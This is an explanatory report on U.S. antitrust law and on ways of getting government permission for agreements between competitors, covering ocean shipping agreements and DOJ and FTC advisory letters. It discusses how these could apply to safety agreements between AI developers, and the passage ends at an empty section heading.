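# Government approval, notification and certification of agreements between competitors, and their use for AI safety agreements

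## What competition law forbids and what advance permission changes

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, bars rival firms from agreeing to stop competing. Many legal systems allow some of those agreements if the firms first notify a public body or obtain its consent. In some cases the firms only file the text of the agreement and wait, while in others an agency hears objectors and issues a written approval. The United States set up such an arrangement for ocean shipping lines in 1916, and later laws did something similar for airlines and exporters. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that the US government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations between rivals, as The Indian Express reported in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026).

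This kind of permission is worth as much as the liability it removes, which can be large in the United States.

### The prohibition and its two tests

Section 1 of the *Sherman Act* (1890) made illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" among the U.S. states or with foreign nations. But every contract restrains somebody's trade. For example, a supplier that promises its stock to one customer can no longer sell it to another. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that Section 1, read literally, would outlaw the whole of private contract law. Courts therefore condemn only unreasonable restraints, or "undue" ones, the word the Supreme Court repeated in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021).

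Courts sort reasonable agreements from unreasonable ones in two ways. Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, are illegal without proof of harm in the particular case. The justification is that these agreements almost always do damage, so a full inquiry into each one would waste effort. All other agreements fall under the rule of reason, under which courts weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, considering the trade concerned and the reasons for the restraint. In 1978 the Supreme Court illustrated this with an English case from 1711, in which the seller of a bakery had promised the buyer not to compete for a limited time in the area it served. The promise kept one baker out of the market for a while, but without such promises few people would pay much for a bakery whose old owner could reopen next door. Lawyers call a restraint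 "ancillary" if it serves a larger legitimate deal and "naked" if it does not.

Agreements to limit output are per se illegal, like price-fixing, because they do the same damage. If all the mills in a valley agree to grind a third less flour, buyers will bid up the price of what is left, even if the mills never discuss prices. An agreement to delay a product's release or cap its supply has the same form, since buyers go without something that at least one firm would otherwise have sold them.

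That is why lawyers worry about pacing agreements, in which AI developers would agree to delay or limit the training or release of models for safety reasons. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) that a court could treat one as an output restriction. It adds that a judge would see rivals who agree to slow down together very differently from rivals who jointly fund safety research while each keeps its own timetable. Felstead, in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), takes the same view of a coordinated pause, though he adds that the result would depend on the precise details of the agreement. These are lawyers' predictions, not court rulings.

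The closest thing to a ruling on the general point is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a U.S. Supreme Court case about college football. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, limited how many games its members could televise. Over two years no team could appear more than six times, or more than four times nationally, and no college could sell its rights outside the plan. The Court called restrictions on price and output "the paradigmatic examples of restraints of trade" that Congress meant to prohibit. It still declined to apply the per se rule, because sports leagues cannot offer their product unless the members agree on some rules. It applied the rule of reason instead, and the NCAA still lost. The lower court had found that colleges would have televised many more games without the plan, and the justices required a competitive justification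 for that reduction without first requiring a detailed study of the market. The NCAA's role as guardian of a cherished tradition did not help it, and the Court noted that good motives do not validate an otherwise anticompetitive practice.

In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense from the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to quote a price until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do inferior work and so endanger the public. The trial court made no finding on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that none was needed. Under the rule of reason, courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition, so they cannot accept the argument that competition is itself dangerous. The Court called that argument a "frontal assault on the basic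 policy of the Sherman Act". An individual engineer could still withhold a price until he understood the job, but it was illegal for engineers to agree with one another to do so.

The Court said that a claim that some industry would do better without competition is "properly addressed to Congress", which may exempt the industry by statute. It also accepted that ethical rules can sometimes promote competition, so the decision does not rule out every joint standard. Lawyers disagree about how much room this leaves for safety cooperation. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's expert panel *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one contributor thought the ordinary rule of reason was adequate for legitimate safety cooperation, while another thought the engineers' case arguably forbids judges to weigh safety gains against competitive harm at all.

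### Who can sue, and for how much

The Justice Department can prosecute a violation of Section 1 as a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and $1 million for an individual, and prison terms of up to ten years. It can also bring a civil suit for an order stopping the conduct, as it did against the engineers, and in practice it keeps criminal charges for plain cartels. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal competition agency, has no criminal powers but can challenge the same agreements under its own statute, which bars unfair methods of competition. State attorneys general can sue for money on behalf of their states' residents under *15 USC 15c* and bring separate claims under state antitrust laws.

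Private plaintiffs are the hardest to satisfy because no official controls them. Under *15 USC 15*, any person whose business or property is injured by an antitrust violation may sue in federal court and recover three times the proven loss (treble damages), plus the costs of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. Liability is also joint and several, so the plaintiff can collect the entire judgment from any one of the firms that took part.

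Under U.S. federal law, a firm that pays the damages for a whole conspiracy cannot make the other members contribute. A customer sued the concrete maker Texas Industries for conspiring with unnamed firms to raise prices. Once those firms were identified, Texas Industries asked the court to make them share any damages. In *Texas Industries, Inc. v. Radcliff Materials, Inc.* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court found no basis in federal law for such a right of contribution.

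Suppose three firms agree to hold back a product, a court finds the agreement illegal, and the buyers prove a loss of $100 million. The judgment is $300 million. The buyers may collect all of it from one firm, perhaps because the other two have run out of money, and that firm cannot recover any of it from the others. An even share of the actual loss would have been about $33 million, so the firm pays nine times that, even if it was the smallest of the three and sold only a tenth of the goods. Under a single-damages rule, the judgment would be $100 million, though one firm might still have to pay it alone.

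### Degrees of protection

Firms can get four degrees of protection from antitrust suits. The weakest is general guidance, in which the agencies explain to all firms how they analyze a type of agreement. The second is enforcement comfort, an agency's statement that it does not now intend to sue over a particular proposal. The Justice Department gives it in a business review letter and the FTC in an advisory opinion. Neither guidance nor comfort binds courts or private plaintiffs. The third is reduced damages, as when firms that notify the government of a research venture face single instead of treble damages, but a judge can still find the agreement illegal and stop it. The strongest is immunity, which legally protects a described agreement from antitrust suits and binds courts and private plaintiffs. Anything the firms do outside the description remains exposed to full penalties.

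Commentators often call all of these "safe harbors", which hides the differences. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* (2026) rightly distinguishes statutory exemptions from guidance, advisory opinions and enforcement discretion. Agencies can also withdraw guidance easily. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They asked for public comments on a replacement in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

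Cybersecurity shows how the weakest degree of advance permission differs from the strongest. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies responded with a joint statement that antitrust was no roadblock to legitimate sharing. Some 20 months later Congress provided by statute that such sharing "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws". According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), the statute may hardly have changed what was legal, but it made companies far more certain where they stood. The article was written by people who had advised the sponsors of a similar bill for AI, so they have a stake in this reading. They are still right that a federal agency's statement of its enforcement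 views gives no defense against a private suit or a claim under state law.

### Five questions for comparing mechanisms

The 2015 statute protects companies without prior approval. Under most mechanisms for rival firms, the companies go to an agency first, and the details of that step vary widely. Five questions cover the important differences.

1. Who must file? Some laws oblige every party to a covered agreement to file it. Others make filing voluntary, and firms that stay away simply keep the ordinary risk of a suit.
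2. Who decides, and by what test? The decision may belong to a competition agency or to the regulator of the industry, and a second agency may have a right to be heard or even a veto. Some tests look only at competition. Others let the agency count wider public benefits, which is the weighing that the engineers could not get from a court.
3. What does the agency's silence mean? In an approval regime an agreement is protected only once the agency says yes, so a slow agency is, for practical purposes, refusing. In a filing regime the agreement is protected once it is filed, or after a waiting period, unless the agency acts. There a slow agency is consenting.
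4. What protection results? It can be any of the four degrees, and it may hold against some plaintiffs and leave others free to sue, state attorneys general among them.
5. How is it undone? Permission may expire, or the agency may withdraw it, or need a court to do so. Firms will also want to know whether they stay protected for what they did while the permission lasted.

### Looking beforehand or judging afterwards

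Under the Sherman Act, courts ordinarily judge agreements after firms have made them. Firms decide for themselves whether their agreement is legal, and they find out whether they were right if somebody sues. The government therefore does not have to read thousands of harmless contracts, and judges can rule on what an agreement actually did.

Its main drawback is that it deters useful agreements. Suppose that lawyers for one of the three firms see a 5 percent chance of losing in court. If that firm had to pay a treble judgment alone, the expected cost would be $15 million, before legal fees. Suppose also that the agreement is worth $8 million to the firm and $50 million to the public. The firm will refuse to sign, because it would bear the expected cost but receive none of the public's $50 million. Single damages would cut the expected cost to $5 million, and the firm would sign. But they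 would encourage a harmful agreement worth $8 million to the same firm just as much. Because a damages rule affects both agreements equally, someone has to review them to distinguish the useful one from the harmful one.

Judging agreements afterwards can also take years. The engineers adopted their ban in July 1964, the government sued in 1972, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1978. Even a quick court order can come too late. In August 1981 a group of football colleges signed a more generous television contract with the broadcaster NBC, and the NCAA threatened to discipline any college that took part. Two colleges, Oklahoma and Georgia, obtained a preliminary injunction against the NCAA the next month, but most of the others were still too nervous to commit, and the NBC contract never took effect.

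Reviewing agreements in advance can catch a bad one before it does harm and give the firms behind a good one an answer they can rely on. But review is slow. Even business review letters and advisory opinions, which promise far less than immunity, often take months, according to Just Security, and a contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel who favored such letters asked for "prompt (!)" replies. An agency that must read every filing also spends most of its time on agreements that nobody would have challenged.

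Another risk is capture, the tendency of an agency to see an industry's interests as its own. The applicants know the business better than the officials do and take part in every proceeding, while the customers who would be harmed by a bad decision are scattered and may not know that a proceeding exists. Safety is a convenient pretext here, and the same contributor recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in its name. A mistaken grant of immunity also blocks the private lawsuits that might have exposed it, so the mistake can last until the agency decides to review it.

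## Ocean carrier agreements: approval from 1916, filing since 1984

Before Congress regulated them, steamship lines that sailed the same routes had formed associations, called conferences, that fixed common rates and divided the cargo among their members. A House committee that investigated the conferences before the First World War thought they brought regular sailings, stable rates and equal treatment of customers, and it doubted that these benefits would survive unrestricted competition. It also found that conferences had abused their power. The committee therefore recommended exempting them from the antitrust laws, but only under government supervision, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Federal Maritime Commission v. Aktiebolaget Svenska Amerika Linien* (1968).

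### Approval under the 1916 Act

Congress took that advice in the Shipping Act of 1916. Section 15 required lines to submit most of their cooperative agreements to a new agency, the U.S. Shipping Board, a predecessor of today's Federal Maritime Commission. An agreement was immune from antitrust law only once the agency approved it. At first the agency could reject an agreement only for unjust discrimination, harm to American commerce, or a breach of a specific rule in the Act. In 1961 Congress added a much broader ground, that the agreement was "contrary to the public interest". The agency could also cancel or modify agreements it had already approved.

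Carnation, which shipped evaporated milk from the West Coast to the Philippines, brought a suit that tested whether carriers could be liable for treble damages over unapproved agreements. In 1957 the Pacific Westbound Conference raised the rate on milk, and the increase lasted until 1962. Carnation alleged that the conference had refused to restore the old rate because a second conference, serving the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, would not agree, and that the two were carrying out rate agreements the Commission had never approved. The lower courts dismissed the suit, reasoning that shipping rates were for the Commission to regulate, or at least that the Commission had to rule first.

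In *Carnation Co. v. Pacific Westbound Conference* (1966), the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts and held that the antitrust laws apply to carriers that implement unapproved rate agreements. The Commission had approved an agreement between the two conferences in 1952, but it concluded that this approval did not cover their later deals. Carnation still had to wait for the Shipping Act proceedings to end before its suit could continue. Even so, carriers now had to worry about whether an approved agreement, perhaps years old, covered each joint decision. They also risked criminal prosecution. In 1979 the defendants in *United States v. Atlantic Container Line* pleaded no contest to criminal antitrust charges and paid fines.

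Two years after *Carnation*, the Svenska case made approval harder to get. Travel agents had complained about two rules of the transatlantic passenger conferences. The tying rule barred agents who booked passengers on conference ships from selling tickets on rival lines. Conference-appointed agents handled 80 percent of transatlantic ship passengers. The unanimity rule let a single conference member block an increase in agents' commissions. The Commission found that this had stopped a majority of members from paying agents more while airlines were competing for the same travelers.

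The Commission disapproved both rules by applying a presumption against restraints that would offend antitrust policy. To overcome it, the carriers had to show that the restraint met "a serious transportation need", secured important public benefits or served a valid purpose of the Shipping Act. The carriers argued that, because Congress had granted the immunity, the Commission should have to prove harm. The Court disagreed, reasoning that an illegal restraint is by its nature in some ways contrary to the public interest, and that carriers with a sufficient justification would still get approval.

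By then the proceedings had lasted eight years, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted, and an appeals court had twice sent the Commission's order back. A reviewer of John McConnell's book *The U.S. Shipping Act of 1984* (1985) wrote in *Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly* that the 1916 Act had failed in its aim of giving conferences immunity. That is the carriers' view, since Congress had offered only conditional immunity. But the lines had good reason to complain about delay and about not knowing what an approval covered.

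### The switch to filing

The Shipping Act of 1984 addressed most of these complaints. Its stated purposes include regulation with "a minimum of government intervention and regulatory costs", words that remain in the U.S. Code. Carriers still had to file their agreements, but an agreement now took effect automatically after a waiting period unless the Commission stopped it. Congress also dropped the public-interest standard and moved the burden of proof from the carriers to the Commission. *The Demise of Regulation in Ocean Shipping* (Sagers 2006) describes one of the act's provisions as meant to undo the Svenska decision.

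Congress also softened *Carnation*. The antitrust laws do not apply to an agreement that is on file and in effect, or to conduct that the parties reasonably believed was covered by such an agreement. If a court or agency later removes the immunity, the carriers remain immune for their earlier conduct.

Cargo owners, whom the trade calls shippers, supported the bill in exchange for new rights in bargaining with carriers and new limits on conference power, according to a commentary on the law in FreightWaves, a freight news service. The idea was that shippers would take over some of the policing that officials had done.

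The Ocean Shipping Reform Act of 1998 went further by letting each line sign confidential contracts with its customers, which a conference could neither forbid nor inspect. This badly weakened the conferences, because a group that sets prices needs to know when a member charges less, and members could now do so secretly. Conferences declined, and the lines moved to alliances, in which they share ships and schedules but each line sets its own prices.

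Later amendments left the filing system in place. In 2018 Congress told the Commission to also consider whether an agreement would substantially weaken competition among carriers when they buy certain services. The Ocean Shipping Reform Act of 2022 followed the shortages and record freight rates of the pandemic and mainly concerned how lines treat customers. According to the American Antitrust Institute (2023), a research group that favors strong enforcement, the act covered late fees on containers, unjust discrimination and unreasonable refusals to carry cargo, and gave the Commission more power to obtain money from violators. The World Shipping Council, the trade association of the big container lines, challenged one of the resulting rules and lost in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to MarineLink's *U.S. Court Upholds FMC Rule on Carrier Refusals to Deal* (2026).

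### How a filing moves through the Commission

A line must file any of seven kinds of agreement it makes with another line, including agreements to set rates, pool cargo or revenue, divide up ports and voyages, limit the volume of cargo, or enter a "cooperative working arrangement". The parties send the Commission the text. Most also fill in a form with data about their trade, though the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) exempts agreements with a low market share. The Commission keeps the data confidential and publishes a notice of the filing.

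Under *Action on Agreements*, a part of the Code of Federal Regulations, an agreement becomes effective 45 days after filing or 30 days after the public notice, whichever is later. The Commission can shorten the wait if the parties ask and explain why. It can also request more information, which stops the waiting period and starts a new one of 45 days when the parties have supplied everything. Parties that refuse can instead send a statement of their reasons, and the 45 days run from that statement. The Commission's only response to a refusal is to ask a federal court to extend the period until the parties substantially comply.

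During this time the staff apply what lawyers still call the Section 6(g) test, after its place in the 1984 Act, though it is now in another part of the U.S. Code. They ask whether the agreement is likely to reduce competition so that service shrinks or costs rise to an "unreasonable" degree, or to weaken competition among carriers as buyers, a ground that Congress added in 2018. Because the harm to service or costs must be unreasonable, the Commission may believe that an agreement will raise rates somewhat and still have no case. The Commission may sue at any time, but if it sues before the agreement takes effect, it has to predict what the agreement will do.

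Even if the Commission finds that an agreement harms competition under Section 6(g), it cannot stop the agreement itself. Its only remedy is to ask a federal court for an injunction. No court has blocked a carrier alliance at its request. The best-known attempt, *Federal Maritime Commission v. City of Los Angeles* (2009), involved a clean-truck program that the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach had planned under a filed agreement. The Commission argued that parts of the program would raise transport costs, but the judge refused a preliminary injunction.

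The Commission had a budget of about $40 million for fiscal 2024 and employs well under two hundred people, who also handle complaints, licenses and price lists. The World Shipping Council's agreement, filed in October 2020, is number 201349, and one filed at the end of May 2024 is number 201429. If the Commission numbers agreements in sequence, it received about 80 new ones in those 43 months, or roughly two a month, plus amendments to older ones. Monitoring probably takes more effort than the first review, because it lasts as long as the agreement does.

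### Gemini and Premier

The Commission can do little in the time it has, as two alliances show. Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd, two of the largest container lines, filed the Gemini Cooperation Agreement to share vessels between the United States and Asia, the Middle East and Europe. Five months later HMM, Ocean Network Express and Yang Ming filed the Premier Alliance agreement, which also lets them discuss and agree on the number and size of the ships they run under it.

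| | Gemini | Premier Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | May 31, 2024 | October 28, 2024 |
| Would have taken effect | July 15, 2024 | December 12, 2024 |
| Commission asked for more data | July 12, 2024 | Early December 2024 |
| Answers complete | July 26, 2024 | December 26, 2024 |
| Took effect | September 9, 2024 | February 9, 2025 |
| Days from filing to effect | 101 | 104 |

Three days before the deadline, the Commission said in *FMC Issues Request for Additional Information Regarding Gemini Agreement* (2024) that the filing lacked the detail needed for a full competitive analysis. The parties answered in two weeks, and the Commission then had 45 days to review the data, reach a finding, and prepare and win a lawsuit. For Premier, the closing notice, *Premier Alliance Agreement Taking Effect* (2025), dates the Commission's request to November 5, but Supply Chain Dive (2025) gives December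 6. The later date fits the Commission's announcement that it was holding back an agreement due to take effect the following week.

Daniel Maffei, then the Commission's chairman, wrote in *Statement of Chairman Daniel B. Maffei on Gemini Cooperation Agreement Taking Effect* (2024) that he had concerns about Gemini's anticompetitive consequences but "no viable way to stop it from taking effect at this time". Commissioners Carl Bentzel and Max Vekich complained in a joint statement (2024) that the Commission gets a total of 90 days to collect the data, analyze them and obtain an injunction. They stressed that letting the agreement take effect was not a judgment in its favor. They supported a bill, H.R. 2710, that would have let the Commission block an agreement by its own order and let third parties join the proceedings.

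Their complaint has merit, though a longer review period would not settle whether Gemini was harmful. The commissioners published no finding either way, and the companies still received full immunity, so customers or state officials who thought the agreement illegal under the Sherman Act could not have tested it in court. The doubts of three commissioners led only to monitoring under this filing regime, but they might have delayed Gemini if it had needed approval.

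Parties to agreements with significant market power send the Commission regular reports and minutes of their meetings. Alliances face the strictest conditions and must also report canceled and delayed sailings. In *Gemini Cooperation Agreement to Take Effect* (2024), the Commission said that its oversight of Gemini would start the day the agreement took effect. In 2024 it also issued a policy on using formal investigations to support findings under the competition test, according to Mondaq's *Notable Federal Maritime Commission (FMC) Rulings*. An investigation can continue after an agreement is in force, which partly makes up for the short review period.

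Outsiders seldom take part, as critics of such systems would expect. Two trade associations commented on the Premier request. When the Commission rewrote its filing and reporting rules in 2004, it received six comments, mostly from carriers or their groups, according to the Federal Register's *Ocean Common Carrier and Marine Terminal Operator Agreements* (2004).

### Policing the boundary in 2026

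When carriers breach the Shipping Act itself, the Commission can cancel an agreement or impose penalties without first going to court. In 2026 it used this power to ask whether an agreement belonged in the system.

The World Shipping Council's members run about 90 percent of the world's liner shipping. In October 2020 the association filed an agreement that let them exchange information and adopt voluntary, non-binding positions on seven subjects, including vessel emissions, dangerous cargo, trade treaties and antitrust law. The agreement took effect the next month without a decision by the Commission. Four amendments that the association filed between 2020 and 2024 also took effect without one. In June 2025 the Commission asked why it should not cancel the agreement.

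The Commission answered in March 2026, in *Order on Investigation* (2026). It relied on *Federal Maritime Commission v. Seatrain Lines*, a 1973 decision in which the Supreme Court read "cooperative working arrangement" to cover only agreements similar to the others on the statutory list, such as those about rates, ports and cargo volumes. The Commission found that talks about competition law, treaties and general lobbying were too far from running ships, and canceled those parts with 60 days' notice. It also had doubts about infrastructure and information technology, but thought the environmental and safety work likely qualified because ballast water, ship fires and lost containers are operational matters.

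The council objected that the Commission had watched the agreement for years without raising any of this. The Commission conceded that the argument had "some force" but replied that an agency may change its approach if it gives reasons. The episode shows a weakness of filing regimes, which is that an agreement can take effect by default without anyone deciding whether the law covers it. In October the council filed a narrower version, which kept safety, security, environmental and port matters and dropped competition policy, treaties and the section on information technology. It was due to take effect on November 16, according to PortNews' *US regulator forces World Shipping Council to narrow carrier cooperation pact* (2026). The members still may not discuss vessel capacity or the terms they offer customers. The law therefore allows rivals to have antitrust immunity for safety talks under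 an agreement that bars them from discussing output or price.

In a second case, Mediterranean Shipping Company (MSC) and the Israeli line ZIM filed a cooperation agreement in November 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. On December 2, 2026, the Commission ordered them to explain why they should not pay penalties over an unfiled master agreement they had signed in September 2024. MarineLink's *FMC Questions MSC, ZIM Over Shipping Agreement Disclosures* (2026) reports that a clause in the master agreement, a right of first refusal over changes in the number of services, appeared to let the lines cut capacity together, which the filed agreement did not allow.

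The Commission learned of the master agreement only in September 2026, more than a year and a half after it began monitoring the pair. It also found late and inaccurate reports on canceled sailings, some with backdated filing dates, according to PortNews' *MSC and ZIM face US enforcement action over allegedly unfiled shipping agreement* (2026). The carriers blamed operational difficulties and unclear reporting rules. They have until February 2, 2027, to respond, and the Commission has made no final finding. But if its account is right, the monitoring was slow and depended on the companies to describe their own cooperation honestly.

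Most of the large sums in 2026 came from cases about individual carriers and their customers. The law firm Jones Walker (2026) counts about $70 million in two rulings and a settlement, including a $45.6 million award against the carrier OOCL to the bankrupt retailer Bed Bath & Beyond. The full Commission can still review that award, which is an initial decision. OOCL sued in a Texas federal court in May, arguing among other things that the Commission's proceedings are unconstitutional because the president cannot readily remove its judges (Liskow & Lewis, *Constitutional Challenge To The FMC*, 2026).

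The Commission also refused four requests in March to impose war-risk surcharges on less than 30 days' notice, according to Mondaq's *The FMC Denies Ocean Carrier Surcharge Special Permission Applications* (2026). The Commission's chairman, Laura DiBella, wanted data linking the surcharges to actual costs. A carrier must justify such a surcharge and get the Commission's permission, but it doesn't have to do either for an alliance that covers three continents.

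### Europe's exemption and the economic evidence

The European Union's consortia block exemption let carriers run joint services without notifying anyone if they met set conditions, mainly a combined market share of no more than 30 percent. In October 2023 the European Commission decided not to renew the exemption, and it expired on April 25, 2024. The Commission found that the exemption saved companies little in legal costs, because few consortia still qualified, and that it no longer helped smaller carriers work together to compete with large ones. Joint services are still legal if they comply with ordinary EU competition law, but carriers now have to judge for themselves whether theirs do.

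Gemini and Premier both began operating in February 2025, ten months after the special European exemption ended, which suggests that large carriers will share ships without it. Both still had American immunity, along with protection from treble damages, so their example does not show whether carriers would share ships without that immunity.

The older case for immunity rested on the economics of scheduled ships. Suppose a voyage costs $3 million whether or not the ship is full, plus $200 in handling for each container. With 3,000 containers on board, the line must charge an average of $1,200 each to break even, but it gains by filling empty space at any price over $200. Carriers feared that competition would push rates toward $200 until lines failed and service became erratic. Sagers points out that this argument was almost entirely theoretical, because normal competition had never really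 existed in the industry before 1998.

Evidence has since gone against the strong version of that argument. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development reviewed the industry in 2002 and found no good evidence that conferences had produced steadier rates or more reliable service than competition would. It recommended ending immunity for joint pricing while still allowing operational cooperation. Conferences then largely disappeared from US trade routes, and scheduled service continued.

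It is harder to tell whether alliances raise rates. The American Antitrust Institute reports that in 2021 the three main alliances carried 91 percent of transpacific trade and 89 percent of transatlantic trade, and it worries that they could limit capacity. But the Commission, in an investigation finished in 2022, attributed the pandemic's record rates to a surge in demand and to congestion, and found that the transpacific market was not concentrated. The two sides disagree partly because they count competitors differently. Lines in an alliance set prices separately but decide together how many ships sail, so counting lines gives more competitors than counting alliances.

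The carriers reply that sharing ships gives customers more sailings and ports than any one line could offer alone, and lets each line fill larger, cheaper vessels. They also say that the alternative to sharing is merger. Congress had a similar concern, according to the Federal Maritime Commission, which describes the exemption as a means to preserve competition and prevent harmful consolidation. The lines have merged heavily anyway, which weakens their argument but doesn't disprove it, because nobody can observe how many would have merged without the alliances.

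## Letters from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, 1939 to 2026

Shipping lines can get antitrust immunity by filing an agreement and waiting. Firms in most other industries can ask the Justice Department or the FTC about a plan, but a favorable answer gives them only reassurance about enforcement, not immunity. The Justice Department has no authority to issue advisory opinions to private parties, so its officials say only whether they currently intend to sue.

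The practice began in about 1939 with the "railroad release", in which the Justice Department's Antitrust Division agreed to forgo criminal proceedings. The Division later gave its views on mergers in the same way. In 1968 it issued regulations for the whole practice, and it amended them in 1973 and 1977. They are now *28 CFR § 50.6 Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*.

### How the Justice Department handles a request

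The firms write to the head of the Antitrust Division and describe conduct they have not yet begun. They must attach all relevant data, complete copies of the operative documents and a detailed account of any oral side agreements. The Division may demand more information, investigate on its own or refuse to consider the request. Its answer applies only to the firms that made the request, so a company that joins the plan later cannot rely on it.

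Many of the requests concern joint ventures and exchanges of business information. The Justice Department's *What Is A Business Review?* describes a faster track for these, available if the firms supply specified material at the start. Firms planning an information exchange must send a sample of everything they would share, name the significant competitors that would not take part, and list the ten largest customers with their yearly purchases. Firms planning a joint venture must also provide their recent business plans for the products concerned and any document that discusses whether the venture is legal. The Division will then make its "best effort" to answer within 60 to 90 days, which it calls a target, not a deadline.

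The Division can state its present enforcement intention, decline to give a view, or take some other position. Firms can rely only on a signed letter, not on the Division's silence. When the Division answers, it makes the request and its letter public. Within 30 days, it adds the supporting information to a file that stays open to the public for a year, except for any part the firms show good cause to withhold.

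Firms may withdraw a request at any time, but the Division may keep their documents and use them for any governmental purpose. A firm that describes a plan of doubtful legality therefore gives a prosecutor evidence that could be used against it.

Under the rule, the Division normally won't review a plan that needs another regulator's approval until that regulator has approved it, unless waiting would impose exceptional burdens or the regulator asks for the review. Even then, the firms may not present the letter to the regulator as proof that the plan doesn't harm competition.

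### Advisory opinions from the FTC

The FTC started giving formal advice in June 1962. Congress had intended the agency to advise businesses from its creation in 1914, according to *Unlocking the Federal Trade Commission's Advisory Opinions* (Parisi 2025), but for decades the FTC left companies to infer the rules from its enforcement cases.

Under the FTC's *Advisory Opinions* rules, 16 CFR 1.1 to 1.4, any person, partnership or corporation may ask for advice on something it proposes to do. The commissioners consider a request themselves if it raises a substantial or novel question without clear precedent, or if their advice would be of significant public interest. Staff may answer other requests. In practice, staff write most of the opinions, even when the applicant asks for the commissioners' view.

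The FTC does not answer hypothetical questions, and it ordinarily declines requests that concern plans already under investigation or would take extensive inquiry. The FTC's *Guidance From Staff of the Bureau of Competition's Health Care Division* explains that staff do not routinely check an applicant's facts and cannot compel customers or competitors to provide any, so it advises firms to ask when the market facts are clear and the answer is unlikely to depend on market power. Many large collaborations do not meet those conditions, although staff may still be able to say whether a plan would be per se illegal.

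Some applicants have received an answer within weeks, but most wait at least several months. The FTC charges no fee and publishes the request along with the opinion. It can refuse to let an applicant withdraw a request, and generally does if the applicant's only reason is that it expects an unfavorable opinion.

In a 1995 opinion, the FTC separately assessed three tuition standards proposed by a body that accredits career schools. The first would have withdrawn accreditation from schools that charged too much, and the second would have made expensive schools justify their fees to students. Parisi reports that the FTC rejected both, comparing the first to price-fixing and relying on the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the engineers to dismiss the argument that competition over tuition was dangerous. It accepted the third, under which the accreditor would collect and publish fees that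 were already public.

In 2013 staff took a more favorable view of a safety-minded plan. The Money Services Round Table, a trade association of companies that transmit money, wanted a database of agents whom its members had dismissed for breaking the law, their contracts or company policies. Shared blacklists can amount to a boycott, but a third party would run this database, members could choose whether to take part, and each would decide for itself whether to hire a listed agent. On those facts, staff saw little reason to recommend a lawsuit.

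### What a favorable letter leaves exposed

Like all assurances about enforcement, neither kind of letter binds courts or private plaintiffs, and FTC staff warn applicants that other government bodies, which include state attorneys general, remain free to challenge the conduct. Publication also lets possible plaintiffs see exactly what the firms plan to do.

Both agencies can also change their minds. A business review letter states only what the Division intends on the day it signs the letter. The Division says it has never brought a criminal case after stating that it did not intend to sue, where the firms had disclosed everything. That can reassure executives who fear prison, but the Division makes no similar claim about civil suits.

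The FTC's commissioners go further and promise not to pursue a firm for what it did in good-faith reliance on advice they later revoke, provided that the firm disclosed all the relevant facts and stopped promptly when told to. The rule on staff advice contains no such promise, so most recipients of FTC opinions do not have one in writing.

If the firms depart materially from the plan they described, the FTC's staff consider that the opinion probably no longer applies, even if the staff have not changed their minds about the original plan. Both agencies refuse to review conduct that has already begun, so firms that are already cooperating can get a letter only for something new.

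### Patents, cyber threats and Wi-Fi

In June 1997 the Justice Department answered nine owners of patents on MPEG-2, a standard for compressing digital video. They wanted to license their patents together through a single company, an arrangement known as a patent pool. When a manufacturer needs every patent in a pool, licensing them together does not reduce competition, because none of the patents can replace another. If two patents did the same job, their owners would normally compete for the manufacturer's business, and a pool would end that competition. The MPEG-2 owners therefore agreed that an independent expert would keep out patents that the standard did not require, and they remained free to license individually. The department said it had no present intention of suing.

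This letter helped to set a pattern. In July 2020 the department reviewed Avanci's platform for licensing 5G patents and found it "unlikely to harm competition", according to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2026), a research group that generally favors restraint in antitrust enforcement. The patent owners' freedom to license separately was again a main safeguard. Published letters can thus help firms that never ask for one, since their lawyers can copy a design the department has accepted.

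The department applied similar reasoning to cybersecurity in October 2014. CyberPoint, a security company, planned a platform called TruSTAR on which members could report attacks anonymously and work together on responses. The department did not intend to challenge the platform because members would share technical information and not prices, costs or output levels. Six months earlier, it had issued its joint policy statement with the FTC, which drew on a letter it had sent to an electricity research institute in 2000. Unlike that statement, which covered every industry and examined no particular plan, the October letter examined CyberPoint's plan and gave assurance only to that company.

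A favorable letter from the department can lose value, as happened with one to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The IEEE publishes the Wi-Fi standards, and in 2014 it proposed new rules for companies that own patents needed to use those standards. Owners who had promised to license on reasonable terms would usually be unable to get a court order stopping a manufacturer from using their technology. The IEEE also recommended ways to calculate a reasonable royalty, which patent owners expected to reduce their income. In February 2015 the department said it had no present intention to challenge the policy.

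In September 2020, under a new administration, the head of the Antitrust Division, Makan Delrahim, sent the IEEE a supplement to the 2015 letter. He complained that people had wrongly cited that letter as an endorsement of the policy, argued that patent owners should be able to seek court orders, and urged the IEEE to consider changing its rules. The department did not sue, but its officials' views on patents had changed, and the IEEE could no longer cite the first letter as confidently. The IEEE loosened both provisions in 2022. A firm that asks for a letter is relying on the policy of the current officials, and it may need its agreement to last after they leave office.

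### Fewer and fewer requests

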